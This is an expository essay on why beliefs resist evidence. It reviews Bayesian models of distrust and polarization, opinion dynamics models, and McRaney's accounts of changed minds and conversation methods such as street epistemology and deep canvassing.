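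The model is relevant to prediction 1, that evidence alone fails or backfires. As long as t is above zero, the announcement moves the listener towards the evidence, though perhaps by only two points. A backfire requires a different kind of suspicion. Suppose she thinks that agencies issue reassurances mainly when they have something to hide, and that an announcement has a 0.9 chance of appearing if the vaccine is dangerous and only 0.6 if it is safe. The ratio is then 1.5, her odds that the vaccine is dangerous rise from 9 to 13.5, and the reassurance raises her probability of danger from 0.90 to 0.93.

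Repetition affects someone who treats each repeat as new evidence. In *Interpretive Blindness* (Asher and Hunter, 2021), a learner gives a probability of 0.6 to the hypothesis that a source is trustworthy and 0.4 to the hypothesis that it isn't. Each message fits the first hypothesis four times as well as the second, so after three messages the learner's confidence in the source is 0.99, although nobody has checked the messages against the world. The learner believes each message because it trusts the source, then counts the message as evidence for the source. Asher and Hunter prove that such a learner eventually gives almost no weight to facts that appear only in rival sources. The result depends on the learner updating on one body of testimony alone, and they argue that people with limited time commonly do something close to that.

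### Assumptions that take the blame

An auxiliary hypothesis is a side assumption that connects a belief to what a person observes, such as "the agency is lying." A prediction depends on both the belief and its side assumptions, so when the prediction fails, either could be at fault. In *How to never be wrong*, the psychologist Samuel Gershman (2018) argues that side assumptions can form a "protective belt" around a belief by absorbing some of the blame for its failures. He holds that beliefs can survive contrary evidence through purely rational reasoning, as well as through motivated reasoning or mental shortcuts, which are common explanations.

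*When Rituals Fail*, a 2025 article that applies this account to religion, gives the example of a rainmaking ritual that brings no rain. The participants may conclude that someone in the community broke a taboo, or that they themselves were not pure enough. How they divide the blame depends on how confident they were in each assumption beforehand.

For example, suppose villagers assign a probability of 0.95 to "the ritual works" and 0.70 to "we were pure enough", and believe it rains if and only if both are true. After one dry day, their belief in the ritual falls only to 0.85, while their belief in their purity, which they were less sure of, falls to 0.10.

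That protection can wear out. If the villagers purify themselves again each time, every new failure needs a new lapse to explain it, and belief in the ritual falls to 0.63 after a second dry day and 0.34 after a third. But if they blame a hidden taboo-breaker who is still among them, that one explanation covers every later failure, and further dry days barely change their belief. The agency's dishonesty is a lasting explanation of the same kind, so repeated announcements have no effect. A persuader facing a belief protected in this way might do better to test the side assumption directly than to keep pointing to failures of the main belief.

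### How two reasonable people can move apart

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two fictional studies, one finding that executions deter crime and the other finding that they don't. Each side ended up more sure of its own position. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, show that this response can be rational, though psychologists long treated it as irrational.

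In one example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both see that white is winning. Alice concludes that Smith is the stronger player because she thinks Smith is playing white, while Bob concludes that Jones is stronger because he thinks Smith is playing black. Both reason correctly from the same evidence, but their different background assumptions lead them to opposite conclusions.

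Jern and colleagues then prove when the same evidence can move two people's beliefs in opposite directions. If the two people agree on how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, and nothing else affects the evidence, they have the same likelihood ratio and their beliefs must move in the same direction, however far apart they started. Their beliefs can move in opposite directions only if a third factor affects what the evidence means and they hold different beliefs about that factor.

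In the death penalty case, the third factor could be expert opinion. Suppose that a study gets the right answer 90% of the time when the experts are right, but only 50% of the time when they are wrong, because of their bias. Two conflicting studies then suggest that the experts are wrong, since the chance of one result each way, in a given order, is 0.25 if they are wrong and 0.09 if they are right. Alice gives 0.80 to the claim that the death penalty deters, and thinks most experts disagree with her. Evidence that the experts are wrong therefore supports her view, and the conflicting studies raise her belief to 0.88. Bob gives the claim 0.20 and thinks most experts accept it, so the same studies lower his belief to 0.12.

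Lord and colleagues' data partly fit the model. After reading a single study, the two groups mostly moved in the same direction, but each moved further when the study favoured its side. They diverged only after reading both studies. The main mismatch with the model is that, in one order of presentation, supporters became slightly more confident after reading the study that opposed their view.

The same method gives an alternative to the dissonance explanation of the 1975 experiment on Christians and the article denying Jesus's divinity. Some Christians expect their faith to be attacked if it is true, so the article can strengthen their belief. In Jern and colleagues' illustrative example, such a believer's confidence rises from 0.82 to 0.87, while a secular reader's falls from 0.18 to 0.14.

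These are possible explanations, and nobody asked the participants in the original studies whether they held the necessary assumptions. With enough freedom to choose background assumptions, a theorist can make almost any response look rational, and critics make much the same complaint about dissonance theory. Jern and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they supplied the assumptions themselves. They showed 417 people a chart of how often patients with certain symptoms had each of four diseases, two from each of two classes. The participants judged which class a new patient's disease belonged to, and then saw two contradictory test results.

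For some participants, one result named a common disease from the class they favoured and the other named a rare disease from the other class. A careful reasoner should discount the result naming the rare disease and grow more confident. For others, the result from the favoured class named its rarer disease and the opposing result named the more common disease in the other class, which should reduce confidence. A control group saw results that named only the class.

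Among people who also had to pick the more accurate test, 43% of the first group became more confident, against 22% of controls, and 63% of the second group became less confident, against 39% of controls. So the background information changed how people read a contradiction, in the direction Bayes' rule predicts. But many people departed from the rule. In the first group, the most common response among those who didn't have to pick a test was to become less confident.

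In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst raises a deeper objection to accounts of this kind. A Bayesian's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs she might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by their probabilities. For example, before the agency speaks, the listener with t at 0.8 expects it to say "safe" with probability 0.28, which would lower her belief to 0.64, and "dangerous" with probability 0.72, which would make her certain. The weighted average is 0.28 × 0.64 + 0.72 × 1, or about 0.90, which is her current belief.

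A Bayesian reasoner can't predict which way her beliefs will move, because if she could, she should have changed them already. Yet people can often make such predictions about themselves. A student choosing between a religious college and a radical one may know well how each would change her politics. Dorst points out that such predictable changes are irrational under standard Bayesian models, including the one by Jern and colleagues.

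Dorst's own solution is that evidence is often ambiguous, meaning that it isn't obvious what a rational person should conclude from it. Someone who finds a flaw in a study knows what to think, but someone who looks and finds none can't tell whether the study is sound or they missed the flaw. A person who searches hard for flaws only in unwelcome studies could therefore drift predictably to one side, even though each search was a sensible way to learn. Dorst proves that predictable polarization can be rational if and only if evidence is ambiguous, provided that rational people never expect to do worse by using evidence than by ignoring it. The proof doesn't establish how much of the drift in actual politics is rational.

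### What separates distrust from motive

Under Bayes' rule, what a listener would like to be true has no effect on what she concludes, but in motivated reasoning it does. The two are hard to tell apart partly because people who want different things usually also have different experiences and trust different sources.

In Kunda's caffeine experiment, the women who drank a lot of coffee may have doubted the article about caffeine's risks to women because they didn't want to believe it. But they had also been drinking coffee for years, perhaps without noticing any harm, which gave them evidence the others lacked. A man's years of coffee drinking would tell him little about a risk to women, so Bayesian updating could also explain why heavy and light coffee drinkers among the men did not differ in how much they believed the article.

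Lord and colleagues distinguished reason from bias differently. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty differed by about 2.5 points on a 17-point scale in how convincing they found the studies. The researchers accepted this difference, since anyone would examine a report of a miraculous cancer cure more sceptically than an ordinary one. They objected when people then used the evidence they had discounted to strengthen the belief that led them to discount it. Jern and colleagues reply that this step can be legitimate too. In their disease task, a person discounts the unlikely test result because of a prior belief, then correctly grows more confident in that belief because of the remaining result.

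The philosopher Mandelbaum rejects the Bayesian picture of belief change altogether and compares the way people update their beliefs to a "psychological immune system" that protects them. The comparison fits the work on self-image better than it fits the disease experiment, where participants had no reason to care which imaginary illness a stranger had. It is plausible that people update roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes when little is at stake for them, and defend themselves when a lot is.

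The two accounts lead to different advice. If the listener resists because she distrusts the source, the persuader should give her reasons to trust it, and reassuring her about her own worth will do little to make her believe the agency. If she resists because the message threatens how she sees herself, a source with better credentials may not change her mind.

### Opinions that spread by averaging

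Researchers in sociology, physics and computer science have built many models of what happens when people talk to one another, which models of single minds do not show. These are usually called opinion dynamics models. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, sort them into models where people choose among fixed options, such as two parties, and models where an opinion is a number on a scale. The second kind is closer to how persuasion researchers measure beliefs.

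The oldest rule of this second kind is due to the psychologist John French and the statistician Morris DeGroot. Each person i gives every person j, including themselves, a weight wᵢⱼ, and the weights add up to 1. In each round, everyone's next opinion is the weighted average of everyone's current opinions:

next xᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ

Suppose Ann's opinion starts at 20 and Ben's at 80. Ann gives Ben's opinion a weight of 0.25, and Ben gives Ann's a weight of 0.5. After one round Ann is at 35 and Ben at 50, and after two they are at about 39 and 43. They eventually converge on 40, closer to Ann's starting point because Ben gives her opinion twice the weight she gives his.

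Under this rule, everyone ends up agreeing unless some people are entirely cut off from the rest. People in real societies continue to disagree, and later models each add some form of resistance to explain why.

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added stubbornness. Each person keeps a permanent attachment to the opinion they started with, of strength sᵢ between 0 and 1:

next xᵢ = sᵢ × (starting opinion of i) + (1 − sᵢ) × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ

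When s is 0, this is DeGroot's rule, and when s is 1, the person's opinion never changes. For values in between, people can settle on different opinions however long they argue, each between where they started and what they keep hearing. If the persuader goes away, the listener drifts back towards their starting opinion, which resembles the fading that Porter and colleagues found two weeks after their fact-checks. Under DeGroot's rule, the listener would stay where the persuader left them.

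### People who listen only to those nearby

Bounded confidence models locate resistance in distance. People pay attention only to opinions within a certain range of their own, written ε. In the version by Guillaume Deffuant, Gérard Weisbuch and colleagues, two people meet at random. If their opinions are no more than ε apart, each moves a fraction μ of the way towards the other, where μ is at most one half. If they are further apart, nothing happens:

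next xᵢ = xᵢ + μ(xⱼ − xᵢ) if |xⱼ − xᵢ| ≤ ε, otherwise xᵢ

Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause proposed a version in which everyone updates at once, each taking the average of all the opinions within range, including their own. The University of Frankfurt's online simulation *Opinion dynamics under bounded confidence* has separate limits on this range for opinions above and below one's own, so a person can be open to views on one side and closed to those on the other.

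This short simulation compares how the models treat a listener who starts at 90 on a 0–100 scale of belief that a vaccine is dangerous and talks repeatedly to a persuader who never changes position. In the DeGroot column, the listener gives the persuader half the weight. In the Friedkin–Johnsen column, the listener's stubbornness is 0.5 and the rest of the weight goes to the persuader. In the bounded confidence columns, ε is 30 and μ is 0.5.

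| Conversations | DeGroot, persuader at 10 | Friedkin–Johnsen, persuader at 10 | Bounded confidence, persuader at 10 | Bounded confidence, persuader at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 90 | 77.5 |
| 2 | 30 | 50 | 90 | 71.3 |
| 3 | 20 | 50 | 90 | 68.1 |
| 4 | 15 | 50 | 90 | 66.6 |

Under bounded confidence, the persuader at 10 is 80 points away and has no effect, however many conversations they have. The one at 65 is 25 points away and moves the listener immediately. After three conversations the listener is at 68.1, close enough for someone at 40 to bring them down to 54 in one conversation. If people behave like this, a persuader should open with a position close to the listener's, or send someone who holds one, and leave the full case for later.

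Glass and Glass (2020), in *Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics*, studied stubborn groups that compete for followers in the Hegselmann–Krause model. In many cases the group that did best was neither too extreme nor too central. Stubborn groups sometimes moderated a society instead of splitting it, and small changes in the model's settings could move all the followers from one group to the other.

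An example with four people shows how sensitive the outcome is to ε. Suppose they start at 10, 30, 60 and 90 and follow the Hegselmann–Krause rule. With ε at 30, the person at 60 is just close enough to those at 30 and 90 to connect the group, and after four rounds all four agree on 47. With ε at 29, the people at 10 and 30 meet at 20, the others never move, and the group stays split between 20, 60 and 90.

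### Researchers who distrust those who disagree

In the models above, no opinion is true or false, and nobody gathers evidence. In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) asked whether people who gather evidence and share all of it honestly could still end up divided. Their example is Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. Doctors who believe it has a chronic form and doctors who don't both want to help patients and read the same research, but each camp distrusts the other's findings.

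In their model, a group of researchers chooses between two treatments. Treatment A works half the time, and everyone knows it. Treatment B works slightly more often, but the researchers know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each starts with a random level of confidence that B is better. Those above 0.5 use B and publish their results, and those below 0.5 use A, which produces no new information. Everyone then updates on all the published results.

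If all the researchers trust one another fully, they always reach agreement, usually on the truth. O'Connor and Weatherall then made trust depend on similarity. When Jill reads Ian's results, the confidence c that she has in them is:

c = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − p)

Here d is the gap between their beliefs, m sets how quickly her mistrust grows with the gap, and p is how likely she thought such results were before he reported them. Her new belief is c times what she would believe if the results were real, plus 1 − c times what she would believe if they weren't. If they agree completely, c is 1 and she takes the results at face value. Once d × m reaches 1, c has fallen to p and his report changes nothing. If m is 2, this happens at a gap of 0.5.

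Small differences can then grow. In one of their examples, a researcher at 0.6 tests B and gets good results, and another at 0.3 hears of them. The first rises to 0.88, but the second discounts the results and reaches only 0.45. Both move towards the truth, but the gap between them widens from 0.30 to 0.43, so the second will discount the next result even more.

Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, half the runs ended with the group permanently divided, 40% with everyone believing the truth and 10% with everyone believing the falsehood. These shares depend on which settings they included, and they warn against taking them too seriously, but the trends are firmer. As mistrust grew, division became more common and a larger share of a divided group believed the falsehood. When mistrust was too mild to divide the group permanently, it still made agreement take two to three times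 as long. Division was less common when treatment B was clearly superior, but with enough mistrust the doubters still weren't won over.

O'Connor and Weatherall compare their model with an earlier one by Hegselmann and Krause, in which everyone listens to others but also feels a slight pull towards the true answer, and everyone eventually finds it. The outcomes differ because even a stubborn person in the Hegselmann–Krause model keeps getting some evidence, while O'Connor and Weatherall's doubters stop testing the better treatment and depend on reports from people they distrust. For prediction 4, that a true case persuades no better than a false one, these models imply that truth has an advantage but mistrust can cancel it, and that people who can check for themselves are much harder to keep in error.

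In a follow-up paper, *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) gave each simulated researcher several unrelated questions and let trust depend on agreement across all of them. The researchers split into factions, and their beliefs on the unrelated questions became strongly correlated, because someone who disagreed with a colleague about one question discounted that colleague's evidence on the rest. The researchers had no ideology, party or group loyalty, so none of these is necessary for factions to form. The model can't show that real factions arise this way, and Weatherall and O'Connor present it only as a possible route.

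### How well the models match people

An opinion model can reproduce a divided society and still be wrong about why it is divided. Stubbornness (as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model), a refusal to consider opinions far from one's own, and mistrust of dissenters all lead to lasting disagreement, so the disagreement alone can't show which one caused it. Measuring opinion change directly may not help either. In the table above, the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen listeners are both at 50 after one conversation, so a researcher who stopped there could not tell the two models apart.

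A model's parameters are also hard to estimate. In *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model*, Borile, Lenti and colleagues (2025) generated data from a slightly randomised version of Deffuant's model with known values of ε and μ, then tried to recover those values by standard statistical methods. Their estimates of the range, ε, grew more accurate with more data, but their estimates of μ stayed too high on average however much data they used. When they estimated both at once, for some settings several quite different pairs of values fitted the data almost equally well.

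These conditions were favourable because the researchers knew everyone's starting opinion, who met whom, and which meetings changed someone's mind. No survey of real people comes close to recording all of this. A rough estimate of ε isn't enough to predict what a group will do, since a range of 30 can bring four people together while a range of 29 can leave them in three camps. In *Opinion dynamics*, a review written mainly for physicists, Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) list connecting models more closely to data as one of the field's continuing tasks.

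One alternative is to test the models' assumptions directly. Besides bounded confidence, many models assume repulsion, in which people who disagree strongly push each other further apart. O'Connor and Weatherall include repulsion in a variant of their model, and cite a study in which conservatives moved away from the scientific consensus on climate change after learning of it. *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts* (Takács, Flache and Mäs, 2016) reports a laboratory test for repulsion.

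In their first experiment, 89 sociology students in Groningen rated their opinions on 31 issues from 0 to 100. The researchers then showed each student one other person's rating on one issue, with no other information about that person, and asked for the student's opinion again. Across 617 such trials, students moved further towards the other person's opinion the more they disagreed with it. The fitted curve gives a shift of about 10 points towards someone whose opinion was 50 points away. Students who moved away did so mainly because they had started very close to the other person's opinion and had little room to move closer.

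The second experiment tested whether disliking a partner would cause repulsion. In some rounds, the 100 participants learned that their partner studied a different subject, had betrayed them in a game involving trust, or had chosen to send them an insulting message. After seeing the partner's opinion, 8.7% moved away from it in these rounds, compared with 7.4% in the other rounds, a difference that chance could easily explain. About a third moved towards the partner in both cases.

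The data also don't support bounded confidence, the idea that people ignore opinions too far from their own. Participants kept their opinions more than half the time after seeing a partner's, but they did so most often when the partner's opinion was close to their own. They didn't move 75% of the time in the nearest quarter of cases, compared with about 51% in both the middle and far ranges. On this evidence, a listener at 90 would be at least as likely to move after meeting a persuader at 10 as after meeting one at 65.

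The experiments' attempt to create dislike had little effect. Average liking for the partner fell only from 60 to 57 on a 100-point scale, still above the neutral midpoint. Participants were mostly students who could assume that their partner was a student too. Takács and colleagues also deliberately left out group membership and excluded questions with a true answer. The results are therefore weak evidence about how a conservative responds to a liberal scientist on climate, where the source belongs to a rival group and the question is factual. They are, however, consistent with Coppock's finding of parallel shifts.

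Most opinion models apply the same updating rule to everyone, although people differ in how easily they change their minds. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to report their belief after every message in a debate with an AI system. About half barely changed their belief. The others changed theirs a lot early on, then partly reverted. The researchers also built a simulated listener whose small network of linked beliefs is updated by a method based on Bayes' rule. A language model rated how human its conversations seemed, giving it 81 out of 100, compared with 80 for real people and about 64 for simulated listeners without such updating. Because the rating measures only resemblance to a human conversation, a simulated listener could score well even if its beliefs change for different reasons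 than people's do.

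## Accounts of changed minds and the conversation methods built on them

Models of belief change need probabilities that few people could state. Journalists and interviewers instead ask people who changed their minds how it happened. David McRaney's *How Minds Change* is based on these accounts and describes conversation methods that he thinks produce such changes.

### The conspiracy theorist who gave up his theory

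McRaney grew up in Mississippi, where he saw no point in arguing with some people about evolution or homosexuality. In 2009 he began writing a blog, and later two books, about the ways people fool themselves. *Book Review*, an anonymous 2023 essay about *How Minds Change* on LessWrong, a forum devoted to better reasoning, recounts this history. According to the essay, McRaney doubted that anyone could talk people out of their beliefs until he heard about Charlie Veitch.

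Veitch was a British activist who made his living from YouTube videos, many of them claiming that the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an inside job. In June 2011 he and four other believers flew to the United States for a BBC series, *Conspiracy Road Trip*. They spent ten days meeting architects, officials and victims' relatives, and took flying lessons over New York. McRaney describes Veitch asking a demolition expert, Brent Blanchard, how jet fuel could have brought down the towers if it doesn't burn hot enough to melt steel. Blanchard answered that the beams only had to bend slightly, because the weight above would then bend them further. He added that rigging the towers with explosives would have taken a large crew months, in full view of everyone who worked there.

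Before the trip ended, Veitch filmed himself in Times Square explaining what he had learned. The other four held on to their theory. They said that Alice Hoagland, whose son died on the plane that crashed in Pennsylvania, was an actress, or that the FBI had brainwashed her. Skeptical Science's *9/11 Truthers*, a blog post about the programme, describes a participant named Charlotte as the firmest in denial. She kept her view even after a voice expert explained that nobody could have faked the passengers' phone calls live. Assuming that witnesses are actors protects a belief in the way Gershman describes, because the same assumption can discredit the next witness too.

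Slate's *You're Not Paranoid if It's True* (2011) reports that after Veitch changed his mind, the donations that had covered his rent dried up, and someone hacked his website and sent his 15,000 subscribers a message calling him a child abuser. His case seems to conflict with McRaney's view that fear of losing one's group is the strongest motive for keeping a belief. According to the LessWrong *Book Review*, McRaney's explanation is that Veitch had already begun to join an unrelated new-age spiritual scene, so he had another group to turn to.

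The reviewer finds the same order of events among people who left the Westboro Baptist Church, a congregation notorious for its hatred of gay people and its protests at soldiers' funerals. McRaney attended a sermon there and later talked to former members. They had left for various reasons, then made friends outside, and only afterwards changed their minds about church doctrine on gay people. Shearer (2024), in *Book Review*, writing for a New Zealand sceptics' society, credits both contact with outsiders and exposure to other ideas. Because the two came together, we can't tell from these stories which one changed their minds. Former members also knew that their families and friends would disown them, as Ann Skea notes in a review of McRaney, so new friendships cannot have made leaving easy.

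Shearer doubts that Veitch is a good test case. After watching Veitch's later videos, he suspects that the conspiracy beliefs were never deeply rooted and that Veitch adopted them to earn money. The donations Veitch lost count against money as the reason he recanted, but how committed he was still matters. Accounts also differ on how much standing in the movement he had to lose. McRaney calls him a leader among the truthers, whereas Slate calls him a relatively minor figure, and the director of the best-known 9/11 conspiracy film had never heard of him.

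### The dress that people saw in two colours

McRaney begins his explanation of how people come to disagree with a photograph of a dress that some internet users saw as blue and black and others as white and gold. The brain corrects for the colour of the light when it judges the colour of an object, but the photograph leaves the lighting unclear. Viewers who assume bluish daylight discount the blue and see white and gold, while those who assume yellowish indoor light discount the yellow and see the dress's real colours, blue and black.

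Neuroscientists at New York University told McRaney that people's assumptions about the light come from experience, so those who spend more time outdoors are more likely to see white and gold. The researchers used this idea to make a new ambiguous image of Crocs worn with socks. Some viewers see grey shoes and green socks, but those used to white tube socks tend to see white socks under a green light, and therefore pink shoes.

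Jern and colleagues showed that the same evidence can move two people in opposite directions only when a third factor is present, such as the lighting of the dress. In a podcast interview carried by Metacast, McRaney says that two people can discover the role of the light if they ask why they see the dress differently, but learn nothing if they insist on their own colours. The example explains how honest disagreement begins, but it gives no reason to think that facts fail to persuade. Someone who sees white and gold can learn that the dress is blue and black and believe it, even if they still see white and gold.

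McRaney also explains why people put off changing their minds, using two terms from the study of how children learn. A child who knows only dogs may call the first horse she sees a big dog. This is assimilation, fitting something new into an existing idea. When a parent corrects her, she has to form a wider category that holds both animals, which is accommodation. Adults have elaborate ideas that are hard to rebuild, so they assimilate for as long as they can.

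How long people hold on to a belief may depend on how much contrary evidence they meet. McRaney described to Clearer Thinking an experiment by the political scientist David Redlawsk, in which people chose a candidate in a mock presidential primary and then received information about the race. Redlawsk varied how much of it suggested that the candidate did not share their values. People who saw a modest amount of this unfavorable information ended up liking their candidate more than people who saw none. When it made up more than roughly 30% of what people saw, they began to revise their opinion. Redlawsk warned that the threshold would differ between people and topics, and that outside a laboratory people can avoid unwelcome news altogether.

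### What "self-persuasion" means in practice

McRaney bases a technique on his claim that all persuasion is self-persuasion. He suggests asking a friend to rate a film from one to ten and, if the friend says eight, asking why it isn't a ten. The friend will list the film's faults, and may well lower the rating, without hearing criticism from anyone else. This fits the essay experiments that Vaidis and colleagues repeated.

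However, the claim is partly true by definition. When his interviewer mentions adverts and politicians that play on people's fears, McRaney classes them as coercion. With those cases excluded, it is less surprising that the remaining listeners seem to persuade themselves.

Three groups of activists built conversation methods on this principle. After California voters banned same-sex marriage in 2008, the Los Angeles LGBT Center sent people door to door to talk to those who disagreed with them, a practice that became deep canvassing. Street epistemology grew out of the New Atheist movement, whose members moved from arguing against religion to questioning how people support any belief. Its best-known practitioner in the book is Anthony Magnabosco, who works in Texas and said his anger at believers faded over six years of conversations. Karen Tamerius of the progressive organisation Smart Politics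 adapted its method from motivational interviewing, which therapists developed after noticing that clients with addictions resisted when told what to do.

The versions in the book differ in detail, but they share a sequence:

1. Build rapport. The persuader makes clear that there will be no shaming and asks permission to explore the other person's reasoning.
2. Ask what the person believes and how strongly, on a scale such as one to ten. The persuader repeats the answer in different words and adopts the person's own definitions.
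3. Ask for the reasons behind the number, and why it isn't higher or lower.
4. Repeat the reasons back and check that the summary is fair.
5. Ask further questions about those reasons, and keep listening and summarising.
6. Thank the person and stop, or offer to continue another day.

McRaney adds a "step zero", in which persuaders ask themselves why they want to change this person's mind.

In his view, rapport matters most because people first check whether a stranger is an enemy who might humiliate them. Asking people to rate their position on a scale makes it easier to discuss. Ellis explains in *'How Minds Change' by David McRaney* that someone who is 90% against abortion can talk about the other 10% without feeling that they have surrendered, and can move from 90 to 80 without leaving their side. An answer at the very end of the scale may mean the person feels threatened, so the persuader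 should go back to putting them at ease. Repeating the person's reasons back to them also helps the persuader, by exposing any wrong guess about why they resist.

The further questions depend on the method. Street epistemologists ask how the person decided their reasons were good. Deep canvassers ask when the person first felt this way and whether they know anyone affected, and they share their own stories. In a conversation Ellis recalls from the book, an elderly woman with conservative views on abortion began to reconsider after remembering a friend who had needed one.

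*Book Review* on LessWrong quotes the book's advice on which method suits which target:

| Method | Meant for | Examples in the book |
|---|---|---|
| Street epistemology | Beliefs about facts | Whether ghosts exist; whether aircraft trails contain mind-control agents |
| Deep canvassing | Attitudes | Whether a chief executive is a bad person; whether a policy will ruin the country |
| Smart Politics | Values | Gun control; immigration reform |
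| Motivational interviewing | Behaviour | Getting vaccinated; recycling |

The categories overlap more than the table shows. Being for or against gun control is an attitude by the usual definition, though it may rest on values. Beliefs about facts may also rest on attitudes, as McRaney showed when he demonstrated street epistemology on Clearer Thinking. The host, Spencer Greenberg, pretended to be 90% sure that the Earth is flat. Asked what would take him to 100%, he said he would have to see for himself the wall of ice that supposedly surrounds the world. McRaney asked how he would feel if he sailed there and found no wall. Greenberg said he would trust some of his sources less. McRaney stopped the demonstration there and explained that most flat-Earthers distrust the government, and with it NASA and scientists, so the conversation should turn to how people decide which experts to trust.

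Greenberg was acting, and a real flat-Earther proved harder to persuade. McRaney interviewed Mark Sargent, a prominent flat-Earther, in front of an audience for nearly an hour. Sargent agreed that he would "quit in a second" if he saw evidence that satisfied him, but he left as convinced as he arrived. McRaney tells persuaders to expect this, since any movement counts as change and a reversal usually takes many conversations. This advice is sensible, but it makes the method's failures hard to recognise.

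### How far the practitioners' experience can be trusted

McRaney was struck that the groups used the same steps in the same order without having heard of one another, and he took this as a sign that they had discovered something about how minds work. But Smart Politics took its method from motivational interviewing, so those two did not arrive at it separately. Several readers of the LessWrong essay also pointed out that missionaries have long held friendly conversations of this kind door to door.

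He describes the groups as having refined their methods by "A/B testing", dropping what failed over thousands of conversations. The Los Angeles canvassers had held about 17,000 by the time he met them. The process was trial and error, without random assignment or a control group. The canvassers also judged success largely by what people said at the end of a friendly talk, and some people may have softened their answers out of politeness.

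Online volunteers often get little feedback on whether they have changed anyone's mind. *The Collaborative Practices and Motivations of Online Communities* (2024), a study of people who respond to misinformation in their spare time, describes weekly sessions in which members practise "logic interviews" and suggest better questions to one another. One volunteer observed that if a viewer repeats a video's arguments to an aunt who follows the QAnon conspiracy theory, nobody can tell whether the arguments had any effect.

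Researchers have tested deep canvassing in randomised field experiments, though the sound ones came after a fabricated study from 2014. McRaney's case for street epistemology rests on practitioners' experience. A controlled test would randomly assign people who share a belief to a street epistemology conversation, an equally friendly conversation in which the same interviewer gives them evidence, or a chat about something else. Weeks later, someone not involved in the conversations would ask how confident they were in the belief. The comparison between the first two groups matters most because it would show whether the questions have any effect beyond that of kindness and time.

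### A complaint about people who argue for a living

The anonymous LessWrong reviewer used the book to criticize the forum's own community, the rationalists. Eliezer Yudkowsky had set out in 2009 to make people in general more reasonable. The reviewer argues that the community instead grew by attracting curious people who already liked strange ideas, and whose average IQ in the forum's surveys was 138. Its writing suited them but not other readers, and some members decided that talking to outsiders was pointless. Yudkowsky was surprised when the hosts of a cryptocurrency podcast took his warnings about AI seriously, and the reviewer reads his surprise as a sign that he had misjudged ordinary listeners.

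The reviewer thinks that most AI researchers don't fully grasp the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and that patient conversation could reach them. The reviewer tried this with a few researchers and had mixed results, though one ended up mostly agreeing.

Readers first objected to the history. One wrote that the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran the community's workshops, noticed early on that lecturing didn't work and switched to listening. Another thought the podcast proved little, because Yudkowsky was there to explain his views and had no reason to explore the hosts' beliefs. Earlier efforts to interest the wider world had also gone badly. The reviewer conceded that the talk of failure was partly bait to keep people reading.

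Other readers questioned the methods. One asked whether people with false beliefs had tried street epistemology and found that it failed, which is needed to show that it favours the truth. Another pointed to the documentary *What Is a Woman?*, whose maker politely repeated people's statements back to them and, in the reader's view, let them discredit themselves. Listening and summarising can therefore be used to embarrass people as well as to understand them.

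A reader who had converted from atheism to Catholicism suggested that relationships matter more than conversations. His girlfriend had not tried to convert him, but over years with her he learned that Catholics did not mean what he had assumed. He later helped teach converts and estimated that 90% of them had a Catholic partner. He admitted that he never saw the couples in which the Catholic had drifted away, so his estimate is not evidence of which direction is more common. Another participant agreed that joining a group probably changes minds more than a ten-minute talk does, but had searched for experiments on it and found none.

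### People who left conspiracy communities

In a more systematic study, *‘I think youtube’s turning me into a flat earther’*, Matthias, Benn and Harkin (2025) interviewed four people who, like Veitch, had been active in online conspiracy communities and then left. Loneliness and upsetting life events had drawn them in, and the community gave them friends and a sense of importance. They said they left mainly because their own experience conflicted with what the community taught.

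Interviews quoted by Matthias and colleagues support McRaney's emphasis on belonging. Some months after leaving, one person found 128 missed calls from the group, along with hateful messages. Another said that members called people's employers, so doubters preferred to leave quietly. The interviewees also disliked debunkers who laughed at them.

But facts mattered to them as well. One read the full sources cited in flat-Earth videos and found that the videos had quoted them selectively. Another said that discovering anyone can read scientific journals completely changed how they learned. The same person remembered watching two journalists debate the makers of a 9/11 conspiracy film without addressing the points that seemed most convincing. That is a complaint about badly chosen evidence, and a persuader who had first asked about those points could have done better.

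*The Cognitive Science of Extremist Ideologies Online* (2021) offers a related explanation of why people leave extremist groups. Members may join because the group's explanations appeal to them, and leave when those explanations stop satisfying them, perhaps after meeting critics. The paper presents this as a possibility to investigate, and adds that offline relationships complicate leaving.

### Arguments on Change My View

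Researchers can use the Reddit forum Change My View to study people while they are still deciding. Users post an opinion with their reasons, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) compared replies that earned a delta with similar replies to the same post that did not. Challengers who joined early did better. A few exchanges with the original poster were associated with success, but long ones usually failed. Successful replies tended to use calmer language and share fewer content words with the original post, which suggests that they raised points the poster had not considered. It was harder to predict from a post whether its author would change their mind at all.

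Monti, Aiello and colleagues (2022), in *The Language of Opinion Change on Social Media*, analysed more than 46,000 posts from the forum and sorted the comments by the social purpose they expressed. Comments that conveyed knowledge, similarity to the poster or trust were the most likely to earn a delta. Comments that expressed conflict were also associated with changed opinions, contrary to the advice to avoid confrontation.

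These studies suggest that new information and a good relationship both help, but the forum's users are unusual. They have asked strangers to prove them wrong, so most of the resistance McRaney worries about may be gone before anyone replies. Commenters also chose which posts to answer, and those who wrote calm, informative comments may have been better at choosing.

### What people who changed their minds cannot tell us

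Nearly all the stories come from people who changed their minds, and studying only those people can make an irrelevant factor look like a cause. Suppose a conspiracy group has 100 members, 70 of whom have close friends outside it. Ten members leave, including seven with such friends. An interviewer who meets only those ten could conclude that outside friends helped them leave. But 63 of the 90 who stayed also had outside friends, the same 70%, so those friendships made no difference in this group.

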